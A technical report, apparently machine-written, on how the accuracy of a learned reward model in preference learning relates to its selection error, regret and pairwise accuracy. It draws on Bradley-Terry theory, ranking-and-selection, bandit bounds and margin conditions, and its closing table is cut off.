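# Does a reward model that ranks responses correctly need accurate reward estimates? Selection error, regret and margins in preference learning

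## Three ways to judge a learned reward

A reward model assigns a number to a response. Developers train it on people's judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores where asking people every time would be too slow or expensive. They can use the scores to choose among several drafts from a language model or to train that model further, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model's scores can be far from the true values. It can also rank the wrong response first, and that response can be much worse than the right one or only slightly worse. A model can do badly on one of these measures and perfectly on another, so the accuracy it needs depends on what its users want from it.

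### From comparisons to scores

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The developers draw prompts from an existing collection, have language models write several responses to each, and ask a human labeller to rank the responses. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

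The usual link between such labels and a numerical reward is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), which nobody observes, and that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, likens this difference to the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings, which estimates each player's chance of winning.

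*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions sufficient for annotators' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Each annotator sees the true reward of each response plus a personal bias for that response, and picks the response that looks higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If the difference is Gaussian, they follow the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a similar shape.

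To fit a reward model r̂, developers choose its parameters so as to minimise the average over all labelled pairs of

log(1 + exp(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen))),

which amounts to maximising the likelihood of the labels. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The fit therefore works hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round. In language modelling a response typically takes part in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out, so N responses bring N/2 labels. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, and the model has to generalise from features of the text.

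### What comparisons leave open

Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so no number of labels can reveal the shift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Theorists choose this amount by convention. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards of all responses to a prompt to sum to zero. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average reward of the responses that the data-collecting model would produce.

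Suppose two responses have true rewards 10.0 and 9.9. A model that scores them 9.9 and 10.0 is off by 0.1 on each but ranks them in the wrong order. A model that scores them 1.1 and 1.0 is off by 8.9 on each but gets the difference exactly right, so its error after centring is zero. Lee and colleagues show that the constant can also disturb a model's fit when numerical ratings are available. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, their error bound for regression on the raw ratings includes a term for whatever the candidates cannot express, including shifts that depend only on the prompt. Regression on differences removes that term. For linear reward functions, however, taking differences can increase the variance of the estimate, so it is not always the better method.

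Unlike the constant, the size of a difference can be estimated from the data, because labellers are inconsistent. If they choose A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference at about 1. If they always choose A, the difference could be anything above zero. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this type carry information about magnitudes, while noiseless ones carry information only about order. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

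In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that, when people only compare responses, a numerical true reward exists beyond the order it induces. They prefer to evaluate a system by how often its responses win these comparisons. Their doubt is fair, and it applies to every measure that subtracts one true reward from another. But where the Bradley–Terry model holds approximately, a reward difference has a concrete meaning as the logarithm of the odds that people would choose one response over the other.

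### Error, wrong choices and regret

Some notation makes the measures exact. The greedy choice ŷ(x) is the response to which the reward model gives its highest score, and y*(x) is the truly best response. The gap at a prompt is the true-reward difference between the best response and the second best. With both rewards centred,

- reward error is ε² = the average over prompts of Σ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))², where the sum runs over the responses y;
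- selection error is the share of prompts on which ŷ(x) ≠ y*(x);
- regret is the average over prompts of r*(x, y*(x)) − r*(x, ŷ(x)).

This report uses Luo and colleagues' definition of reward error, which counts every response equally. Lee and colleagues weight responses by how often the data-collecting model produces them, so errors on rare responses have little effect on the total. Zhu and colleagues call regret "suboptimality" and judge a reward model by it, arguing that the main purpose of a learned reward is to train a policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls it "temperature-zero regret" because it concerns a choice made without randomness, and relates it to the "simple regret" of bandit problems. Unlike selection error, which only counts wrong choices, regret measures how much reward each one loses. That loss is at least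 the gap at that prompt, and it is larger if the model picks something worse than the second-best response.

"Consistency" can mean that an estimate converges on the truth as data grow, that selection error goes to zero (selection consistency), or that a model orders responses as the true reward does (order consistency). "Regret" here always means the loss from the greedy choice, but it also names a theory of how people form preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) defend that theory in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, arguing that people favour the behaviour that departs least from optimal decisions, whatever reward it collected.

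Benchmarks often report a different measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders correctly. Most pairs do not include the best response. With 100 responses, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs do. A model that swaps the top two responses and orders the rest correctly gets 4,949 pairs right but still selects the wrong response. If a model instead ranks the best response first and reverses the order of all the others, it gets only 99 pairs right, or 2%, but has no regret.

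*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing selection than earlier benchmarks, which mostly showed a reward model one good and one bad response, so that guessing scored 50%. On most of RewardBench 2, the model must give its highest score to the single correct response among four, and guessing scores 25%. The correct response must score higher than each of the other three, so a model that got each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, would pick the correct response only 73% of the time. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, although part of that drop may come from the new and more difficult prompts. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1 overall and 66.3 on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

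### A small example

The table has two prompts with three responses each, A, B and C. The first row gives the true rewards, and the other rows give the estimates of four hypothetical reward models. The true rewards of the best two responses differ by only 0.01 at prompt 1 and by 4 at prompt 2.

| Scores | Prompt 1 (A, B, C) | Prompt 2 (A, B, C) | Reward error ε² | Selection error | Regret | Pairwise accuracy |
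|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00, 0.99, −1.99 | 3, −1, −2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| True reward × 100 | 100, 99, −199 | 300, −100, −200 | about 97,700 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Lower two swapped | 1.00, −1.99, 0.99 | 3, −2, −1 | 9.88 | 0% | 0 | 67% |
| Wrong at the near-tie | 0.99, 1.00, −1.99 | 3, −1, −2 | 0.0001 | 50% | 0.005 | 83% |
| Wrong at the large gap | 1.00, 0.99, −1.99 | 0.99, 1.01, −2 | 4.04 | 50% | 2 | 83% |

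The model with by far the largest reward error always selects the best response. It multiplies r* by 100, but any strictly increasing function h would also keep regret at zero, because the response with the highest r* also has the highest h(r*). Cubing the rewards at prompt 2 gives 27, −1 and −8, and A still has the highest reward. The function can differ from prompt to prompt. Sriraman and Block object to squared error as a measure of reward models because rescaling a model changes its squared error without changing its selections. They also define a pairwise error, based on how often the two rewards rank a random pair of responses differently, which can be zero while squared error is arbitrarily large.

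The last two rows of the table have the same selection error and the same pairwise accuracy, yet one regret is 400 times the other. The mistake hardly matters at the near-tie, where people would choose A over B only 50.25% of the time, but at the large gap they would choose A 98% of the time. The size of the gap determines both how much harm a wrong choice does and how easily a small reward error can cause one. A margin condition, which is an assumption about how many prompts have small gaps, lets one derive rates from this relation.

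### Why accurate scores suffice

Low reward error does guarantee low regret. Let e be the largest absolute error that the reward model makes on any response to a given prompt, and write y* and ŷ for the best response and the greedy choice there. Then

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) = [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)]

≤ e + 0 + e = 2e.

The middle bracket cannot be positive because ŷ has the highest score under r̂. The last row of the table shows that the factor of two is nearly unavoidable, since at prompt 2 the largest error is 2.01 and the regret is 4, just under the bound of 4.02. The same bound applies whenever someone optimises an estimate. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for example, a rule that recovers a person's priority weights to within ε has regret of at most 2ε.

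Two consequences follow. First, a wrong choice has regret of at least the gap, so the greedy choice at a prompt must be correct if e is less than half the gap there. Second, e at each prompt is at most the square root of the summed squared errors, so the average regret over prompts is at most 2ε. This second result requires a reward error that counts every response equally. It fails when the average gives little weight to rare responses, because the greedy choice may be one of them.

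A small worst-case error e guarantees small regret, but a large e does not imply large regret. For the model that multiplies rewards by 100, e at prompt 2 is 297 and the bound allows a regret of 594, while the actual regret is zero. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), which studies the choice among policies by their estimated value, gives a sharper bound. It replaces the two worst-case errors with the error in the estimated difference between the chosen option and the best one. Errors that the two options share, such as a per-prompt constant, cancel out. The rescaled model makes the differences between distinct responses 100 times too large, but a greedy choice depends only on the signs of those differences, so the model still chooses the best response. The chosen and best options are therefore the same, the error in their estimated difference is zero, and the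 sharper bound equals the actual regret.

### What the reward is for

Other uses of a reward model depend on more than which response scores highest. If a policy samples responses at random, with higher-scored ones more likely, multiplying the scores by 100 changes the policy. Training a language model depends on how strongly the reward separates the responses the model currently produces, including mediocre ones. Benchmark results also suggest that these uses place different demands on a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. For RLHF, they advise against just picking the top model on a benchmark, because the reward model also has to suit the language model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative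 correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the language models trained with them.

Skalse and colleagues offer a test that assumes unlimited data. A source of labels is good enough for a use if every reward that fits the labels leads to the same result in that use. With a finite number of labels, the reward model will have some error, so we need to know which kind of error has to be small for each use and how quickly it shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

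## Two responses compared many times

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and A is better by a gap u, so people prefer A with probability p = σ(u). Developers collect n independent comparisons, say from n different labellers, and A wins W of them. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates the gap as log(W/(n − W)), which is positive exactly when A has won more than half. The greedy choice is therefore the response with the most votes, and the selection error is the probability that the majority is wrong.

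### Choosing the better response

Count each comparison as −1 if A wins and +1 if B wins, and let S be the total. The majority choice can be wrong only if S ≥ 0. For any s > 0, the quantity e^(sS) is at least 1 whenever S ≥ 0, and it is never negative, so

P(wrong choice) ≤ the average of e^(sS) = (p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s)^n.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = u/2, where both terms in the bracket equal √(p(1 − p)). This square root is 1/(2cosh(u/2)), where cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2 is 1 at zero and grows in both directions. Hence

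P(wrong choice) ≤ (1/cosh(u/2))^n.

After 50 comparisons, the bound is about 0.25% for a gap of 1 and below 10⁻²⁸ for a gap of 4. For a gap of 1, the true figure is nearer 0.03% if a coin toss settles ties, and every 20 more comparisons divide the bound by about 11.

Engineers who compare designs by simulation noticed this pattern earlier. Dai (1996), in *Convergence Properties of Ordinal Comparison*, gives the example of a production line with 10 machines and 50 buffer spaces, which has more than 100 billion possible layouts. The error in each design's estimated performance shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the simulation time. Experiments had found that the order of the designs settled much sooner, and Dai proves that for several common kinds of simulation the chance of picking a bad design falls exponentially with t. For normally distributed data, the exponent is proportional to the squared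 difference in performance between designs. The same is true for two responses when the gap is small, because log cosh(u/2) is then about u²/8.

The exponential rate requires an assumption about the noise. If we know only that the variance of the estimates shrinks as 1/t, we can guarantee only that the error shrinks as 1/t, and Dai constructs a case in which it shrinks no faster. A comparison has only two outcomes, so it easily satisfies the stronger conditions needed for the exponential rate. Extra comparisons do not always help, however, as with the extra data in another of Dai's examples. If a coin toss breaks ties, the majority choice is right exactly as often with two comparisons as with one.

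*A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization* (Glynn and Juneja, 2004) derives the exact exponent at which selection error decays for a wide range of distributions. For two options that each succeed or fail at random, with success rates at least δ apart, it bounds the error by (1 − δ²)^(n/2), where n is the total number of trials. The earlier bound has the same form, because 1/cosh²(u/2) equals 1 − δ² when δ is the difference between A's and B's chances of winning a comparison.

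### Measuring the gap

The share of comparisons that A wins has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). The fitted gap is the log-odds of that share, and near p the log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share does. Multiplying the two gives the usual large-sample standard error of the fitted gap:

1/√(n p(1 − p)) = 2cosh(u/2)/√n.

A larger gap u increases cosh(u/2), which lowers the chance of a wrong choice but raises the standard error. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is 0.32 at a gap of 1 and about 1.06 at a gap of 4. The next table gives the number of comparisons each task needs. The third column uses the bound, so it somewhat overstates the number needed.

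| Gap u | Share of people preferring A | Comparisons for a wrong choice below 1% | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,686 | 401 |
| 1 | 73% | 39 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 11 | 952 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 | 5,662 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 40,543 |

When one response is strongly preferred, it is easy to tell which is better but hard to estimate the reward gap precisely. Once the gap is large, each additional unit multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by almost e, or about 2.7. Near a tie, the gap is easier to estimate but its sign is harder to determine, because a standard error of 0.1 is too large to reliably determine the sign of a gap of 0.1.

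These figures are for absolute error. The error as a percentage of the gap is smallest when the gap is about 2.4, where roughly 92% of people prefer A, and it grows for smaller or larger gaps.

### When one response always wins

At a gap of 4, the standard error of 1.06 is a little misleading. A wins all 50 comparisons in about 40% of samples, which makes the fitted gap, log(W/(n − W)), infinite. In another 37% A wins 49, which gives a fitted gap of 3.9, and in 17% A wins 48, which gives 3.2. No result gives a fitted gap between 3.9 and infinity, so 50 comparisons cannot reliably distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. If A wins all 50, the result rules out gaps below about 2.8 at 95% confidence but sets no upper limit.

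Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, study this problem for many items. They say the maximum-likelihood estimate "does not exist" when an item wins all its comparisons, because raising its score always improves the fit. Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) had found that the fit is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. For two responses, each must have won at least once.

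To guarantee a finite fit, theoretical work often assumes that all scores lie within a known range. The fitted gap for an unbeaten response is then the largest one the range allows. Bong and Rinaldo consider such prior knowledge unrealistic in many settings. Their error bound does not require it and instead uses the Fisher information, which measures how much information a comparison gives about the scores. For a pair with gap u, the information in one comparison is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at a tie, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and less than 0.02 at a gap of 4.

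None of this harms the greedy choice, which picks A whether the fitted gap is 4 or infinite. For uses that depend on the size of the gap, one option is to record response times as well as choices. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information in those cases. For weak preferences they add little but do no harm. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that, for linear reward functions, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the magnitude of the rewards. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth under a standard model of decision-making, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response times as a signal of preference strength,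 but without modelling their full distribution. It cites evidence that response times often correlate with the reward differences that models learn from choices alone. The method relies on response times reflecting preference strength, but people can also be slow because a response is long or because they are distracted.

### Gaps that shrink as the data grow

So far the gap has stayed fixed while n increased. A guarantee that covers every gap has to allow for the worst one, which depends on n. The regret is u times the chance of a wrong choice, so for small gaps the bound on regret is roughly

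u · exp(−nu²/8).

This is largest at u = 2/√n, where it equals about 1.2/√n. As the gap grows, each mistake loses more reward, but mistakes become rarer.

The bound has the right shape but is too pessimistic by a factor of more than three. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, solve the problem exactly for a normally distributed option whose true mean may lie above or below a known standard. If one observation has standard deviation s, the worst difference is 0.752s/√n, the chance of a wrong choice there is 22.6%, and the expected loss is 0.170s/√n. Near a tie, a Bradley–Terry comparison is roughly equivalent to observing the gap with a standard deviation of 2. The worst gap is therefore about 1.5/√n and the worst regret about 0.34/√n. Exact calculations for 50 comparisons, with a coin toss for ties, agree:

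| Gap u | Share of people preferring A | Chance of a wrong choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 48.6% | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 24% | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.0% | 0.020 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 0.0003 |

Going from 50 to 200 comparisons reduces the error bound at a gap of 1 from 0.25% to about 4 in 100 billion, but it only halves the worst-case regret, from 0.048 to 0.024. Every other rule also has a regret of order 1/√n at some gap, because the majority choice is right at least as often as any other rule when A and B are equally likely to be the better one.

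Selection error has no uniform rate, because for any n there is a gap so small that the majority choice is barely better than a coin toss. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why no procedure can avoid this. The chance of choosing A normally changes continuously with the gap. If a procedure chose A at least 95% of the time whenever A was better by any amount, and at most 5% of the time whenever B was, that chance would have to jump from 5% to 95% at the tie.

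To guarantee a correct selection, statisticians therefore had to specify which differences mattered. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, proposed choosing the number of observations so that a correct ranking has the desired probability when the means differ by specified amounts. Hong and colleagues trace the "indifference zone" to this paper. It is a threshold δ for the smallest difference worth detecting, and the guarantee applies only when the best option leads by more than δ. For a threshold of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale and a 5% chance of error, the bound above gives about 600 comparisons, while a normal approximation suggests that about 270 are enough.

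*A Single-Sample Multiple-Decision Procedure for Selecting the Multinomial Event* studies a problem even closer to preference data, finding the most probable of several outcomes. The paper's procedure guarantees a correct selection whenever the largest probability is at least θ* times the second largest. With two responses, that ratio is p/(1 − p) = e^u, so the reward gap u must be at least log θ*.

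A threshold of this kind is partly arbitrary and can lead to far more sampling than the decision is worth. Chick and colleagues add the cost of sampling to the expected loss from a wrong choice and minimise the worst-case total. In their example, one observation costs 1 unit and has a standard deviation of 100,000. The best plan takes about 416 observations, and at the least favourable difference between the options it picks the wrong one 22.6% of the time, for an expected loss of about 833 units. Guaranteeing 95% correct selection at every difference of 2,000 or more would take about 6,350 additional observations, which cost far more than the mistakes they could prevent. This approach requires sampling costs and rewards to share a unit, which is much less natural for a reward inferred from people's preferences than for a firm choosing a factory layout.

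Research on bandits makes the same distinction. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly tries one of K options, called arms, and sees a random payoff each time. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) judge the learner only by the arm it recommends at the end, as when a cosmetics company tests several formulas before selling one. Their measure, simple regret, is the bandit counterpart of the regret from a greedy choice. For fixed payoff distributions, it can fall exponentially with the number of tries n, but the best guarantee that holds for all distributions falls only as 1/√n. They also consider scoring the recommendation only as right or wrong, which they call "not suited for a distribution-free analysis".

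*Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) points out that error probability still gives an upper limit on simple regret, because the expected loss is at most the largest possible loss times the chance of a wrong choice. But that limit is almost useless near a tie. At a gap of 0.01 in the table, the chance of a wrong choice is 48.6%, while the regret is only 0.005.

### More than two responses

With K responses, suppose that labellers compare every pair m times and developers pick the response that beats each of the others. The best response can fail only by losing or tying against at least one rival. If it leads all of them by at least u, the chance of that is at most

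(K − 1) · (1/cosh(u/2))^m.

At a gap of 1, keeping this below 1% takes 39 comparisons per pair for two responses, 57 for ten and 77 for a hundred. The number per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, but there are also many more pairs to compare.

For fixed gaps, the error still falls exponentially with the number of samples, and the closest rivals account for most of it. Glynn and Juneja take the rival most likely to beat the best option and show that the chance of a false selection is at least the chance of losing to that rival and at most K − 1 times it. In the long run, that rival alone therefore determines the exponent, so it helps to sample unevenly. Under their optimal allocation, all rivals are about equally likely to displace the best option. With normal data of equal variance and many rivals, a rival half as far behind the best option as another should receive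 about four times as many samples.

The bandit literature commonly measures difficulty by H, the sum of 1/gap² over all options except the best. One option with a gap of 0.1 adds 100 to H, while nine options with gaps of 0.5 add only 36 in total. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a method that drops the weakest option at each stage. It reports that with n trials and K options, the method's simple regret is of order exp(−c·n/(H log K)), for a constant c. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proves that the log K is unavoidable when H is not known in advance, since every strategy has an error of at least about that size on some problem.

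Bubeck and colleagues show that the worst-case simple regret of any strategy, across all gaps, is at least √(K/n)/20 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Trying every arm equally often and recommending the one with the best average comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. They also find that earning rewards during the trial conflicts with choosing well at the end. With three or more arms, a learner that keeps its losses as low as possible rarely tries inferior arms, so its simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n.

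A third response also complicates the indifference zone. If there are only two responses and they differ by at most δ, choosing the worse one loses at most δ, so a guarantee for larger gaps is enough. With more responses, several can be within δ of the best while others are much worse. Hong and colleagues note that a procedure with the usual guarantee may then select a good response less often than promised, and they cite counterexamples.

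Labellers don't have to compare every pair, because a Bradley–Terry fit can also use indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit will put A above C without a direct comparison. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, prove that maximum likelihood is optimal for finding the best k items from such incomplete data, whether the aim is to find all k or as many of them as possible. The spectral method, a popular alternative, is in general worse.

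This still requires comparisons that link the items. Language-model data often lack them because most responses appear in only one comparison. A reward model therefore has to combine evidence from different prompts, some with near-ties and others with clear winners.

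## Many prompts with gaps of different sizes: the margin condition in classification

A reward model is most likely to choose wrongly at near-ties, where each mistake loses little, so the total loss from its mistakes depends on how common near-ties are. Statisticians worked this out for classification, the task of predicting a yes-or-no label from the features of a case. Audibert and Tsybakov proved the main results in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (2007), after circulating them in a 2005 preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*.

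A plug-in classifier estimates the probability of a "yes" and answers "yes" if the estimate is at least one half. A Bradley–Terry reward model does the same when each prompt has two responses, A and B, and the label records whether a labeller preferred A. It picks A when the estimated probability that people prefer A is above one half.

Audibert and Tsybakov measure excess risk, which is how much more often a classifier mispredicts a label than one that knows the true probabilities. When the true rewards of two responses differ by u, picking the worse one adds 2σ(u) − 1 to the excess risk at that prompt, which is about u/2 when u is small. Excess risk is therefore roughly half the regret when gaps are small, and the two shrink at the same rate as long as the true rewards lie in a fixed range.

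### How common near-ties are

The margin condition limits the share of prompts with small gaps. For some constants C and κ, and for every t > 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ C t^κ.

A larger κ means near-ties are rarer. With C = 1, at most 10% of prompts can have a gap below 0.1 if κ = 1, and at most 0.1% if κ = 3. Setting κ = 0 imposes no restriction, since a share of prompts can never exceed 1. The hard margin, often written κ = ∞, is the other extreme, where every gap is at least some fixed positive number.

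An early version of the margin condition appears in Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, which studies how to decide which of two populations an observation came from. The condition limits the size of the region where the two populations have nearly equal densities. Its exponent κ depends on how steeply the difference between the densities passes through zero. κ is 1 if the difference has a nonzero slope at the boundary, and 1/(r + 1) if its first r derivatives vanish there. Similarly, if the reward difference between two responses equals x³ for some evenly spread feature x of the prompt, κ is 1/3 because the first two derivatives of x³ vanish at zero.

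With many responses per prompt, C matters as much as κ. Suppose the rewards of K responses are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best response beats the second best by at most t with probability 1 − (1 − t)^K, or about Kt for small t, so κ is 1 but C is K. With 100 responses, the gap is less than 0.01 on 63% of prompts.

The condition is hard to check on real preference data, because it concerns the prompts whose gaps are the hardest to distinguish from zero.

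### From reward error to wrong choices

As before, let e be the largest error in the estimated reward of any response to a prompt. The average of e² over prompts is at most ε². A wrong choice loses at least the gap and at most 2e, so wrong choices can occur only on prompts where the gap is at most 2e.

To bound the selection error, pick any threshold t. Prompts with a gap of at most t make up no more than a share C t^κ of the total. At any other prompt, a wrong choice requires e > t/2. That can happen on at most 4ε²/t² of prompts, since otherwise the average of e² would exceed ε². Hence

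selection error ≤ C t^κ + 4ε²/t².

For regret, sort the wrong choices by how much they lose. A choice that loses at most t can occur only where the gap is at most t, so these choices contribute at most t · C t^κ. If a choice loses more than t, then 2e > t, and the loss is at most 2e, which is less than 4e²/t. Adding the two parts gives

regret ≤ C t^(1+κ) + 4ε²/t.

Sorting prompts by loss instead of by gap makes the argument work for more than two responses. When the best two responses to a prompt nearly tie, the model might pick a third that is much worse, but only if it makes a large error in its reward estimates for that prompt.

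Lowering t reduces the first term of each bound and raises the second. Up to a constant, the best threshold is t = (ε²)^(1/(2+κ)) in both cases, so

- regret is at most of order (ε²)^((1+κ)/(2+κ));
- selection error is at most of order (ε²)^(κ/(2+κ)).

The regret bound for two classes is a lemma in Audibert and Tsybakov. The preprint also bounds selection error, but its stated exponent is missing a factor of κ that appears in the proof.

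The bounds improve if the error on every response is at most a known limit δ. A wrong choice is then possible only when the gap is at most 2δ, and it loses at most 2δ. The selection error is therefore at most C(2δ)^κ, and the regret is at most C(2δ)^(1+κ). The table leaves out constants.

| κ | Regret, from ε² | Selection error, from ε² | Regret, from δ | Selection error, from δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
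| 0 (no assumption) | (ε²)^(1/2) | no useful bound | δ | no useful bound |
| 1 | (ε²)^(2/3) | (ε²)^(1/3) | δ² | δ |
| 3 | (ε²)^(4/5) | (ε²)^(3/5) | δ⁴ | δ³ |
| ∞ (hard margin) | ε² | ε² | 0 for small δ | 0 for small δ |

When ε² falls by a factor of 100, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 without a margin condition, by about 22 when κ = 1, and by 100 under a hard margin. The bound on selection error falls by a factor of only 4.6 when κ = 1.

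### A reward model that is wrong only at near-ties

No general argument can improve these exponents. Suppose prompts are spread evenly over [0, 1], and prompt s has two responses with true rewards s/2 and −s/2. The gap is s, so κ = 1 and C = 1. Suppose also that a reward model swaps the two scores when s < t and gives the exact rewards otherwise. Its selection error is t, and its regret is the integral of s from 0 to t, or t²/2. Each swapped score is off by s, so the reward error is the integral of 2s² from 0 to t, or 2t³/3.

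At t = 0.1, the model picks the wrong response on 10% of prompts, with a regret of 0.005 and a reward error of about 0.00067. Selection error is proportional to t, regret to t² and reward error to t³, so selection error grows as the 1/3 power of reward error and regret as the 2/3 power, as in the table. For any other κ, we get the matching exponents by changing the distribution of gaps so that a share t^κ of prompts has a gap below t. The model also attains the rates for a uniform error limit, because its largest error is t.

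This model concentrates all its error where it does the most damage. If a second model had the same reward error of 0.00067 but spread it evenly over all prompts and both responses, each score would be off by about 0.018 and each estimated difference by at most 0.037. The second model could then be wrong on at most 3.7% of prompts, and its regret would be at most 0.00067, less than a seventh of the first model's. Both models have the same average squared error, so a bound based on that error has to allow for the worse one.

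### From regret to selection error

Low selection error implies low regret whenever rewards lie in a limited range, but the converse needs a margin condition. Wrong choices at gaps of at most t affect no more than C t^κ of prompts. Every other wrong choice loses more than t, so a model with regret R can make such choices on at most R/t of prompts. Balancing the two terms gives

selection error ≤ a constant × R^(κ/(1+κ)).

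In the example above, a regret of 0.005 corresponds to a selection error of √(2 × 0.005) = 10%, which matches the exponent of 1/2 for κ = 1. Under a hard margin, selection error is at most the regret divided by the smallest gap.

Without a margin condition, the exponent is zero, and low regret does not guarantee low selection error. If every prompt has a gap of 0.001, a model that always picks the worse of two responses has a selection error of 100% but a regret of 0.001. For a fixed collection of prompts, however, the margin condition is needed only to bound how fast selection error falls as reward error falls. Selection error goes to zero with reward error even without the condition, because the share of prompts with a gap between 0 and t goes to zero as t does.

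If two responses share the highest reward, choosing either loses nothing, so neither choice should count as an error. The gap should then be measured from the highest reward to the next lower one. The margin condition excludes ties by requiring 0 < gap, and Audibert and Tsybakov compare a classifier with an ideal rule that agrees with it wherever the two labels are equally likely. If only one of the tied responses counted as correct, and a fifth of all prompts had ties, a model that broke them at random would have a selection error of at least 10% however much data it had.

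### How fast regret falls with more data

Suppose first that every prompt receives its own n comparisons. With two responses, the worst-case regret is of order 1/√n and occurs only at gaps of about that size. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a share of order 1/√n of prompts have gaps that small. The normal approximation for near-ties then gives an average regret of about 1/n and a selection error of about 0.8/√n. With 50 comparisons per prompt, the average regret is 0.02 and the selection error is 11%. With 200, they fall to 0.005 and 5.6%. Quadrupling the data divides the average regret by four but only halves the worst-case regret.

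Audibert and Tsybakov generalise this calculation. They assume that, at almost every x, the chance that the estimated probability is off by δ or more is at most C₁ exp(−C₂ a δ²), where a grows with the amount of data. They then sort the cases into bands by gap size, with gaps up to 1/√a in the first band, from 1/√a to 2/√a in the second, from 2/√a to 4/√a in the third, and so on. From one band to the next, the loss per mistake doubles and the bound on the number of cases grows by a factor of 2^κ. But the chance of a mistake falls so quickly that the total regret is at most a constant times the bound for the lowest band. That band contributes a loss of at most 1/√a on a share of cases of order (1/√a)^κ, so regret is at most of order a^(−(1+κ)/2).

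If each prompt appears only once, the classifier has to learn from similar prompts, and a grows more slowly than n. Audibert and Tsybakov describe each case by d numerical features and assume that the true probability is a function of these features with smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has). Their estimator fits a polynomial to the labels near each point and achieves a = n^(2β/(2β+d)).

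That rate requires the strong density assumption, under which the density of cases lies between two positive constants throughout a region without thin spikes. The mild density assumption keeps only the upper limit, so data may be scarce in some places, including near the boundary where the better label changes. The table shows the best possible guarantee under each assumption, with an example in which β = 2, d = 4 and κ = 1.

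| Assumptions | Regret | Rate in the example | Data needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin condition | n^(−β/(2β+d)) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
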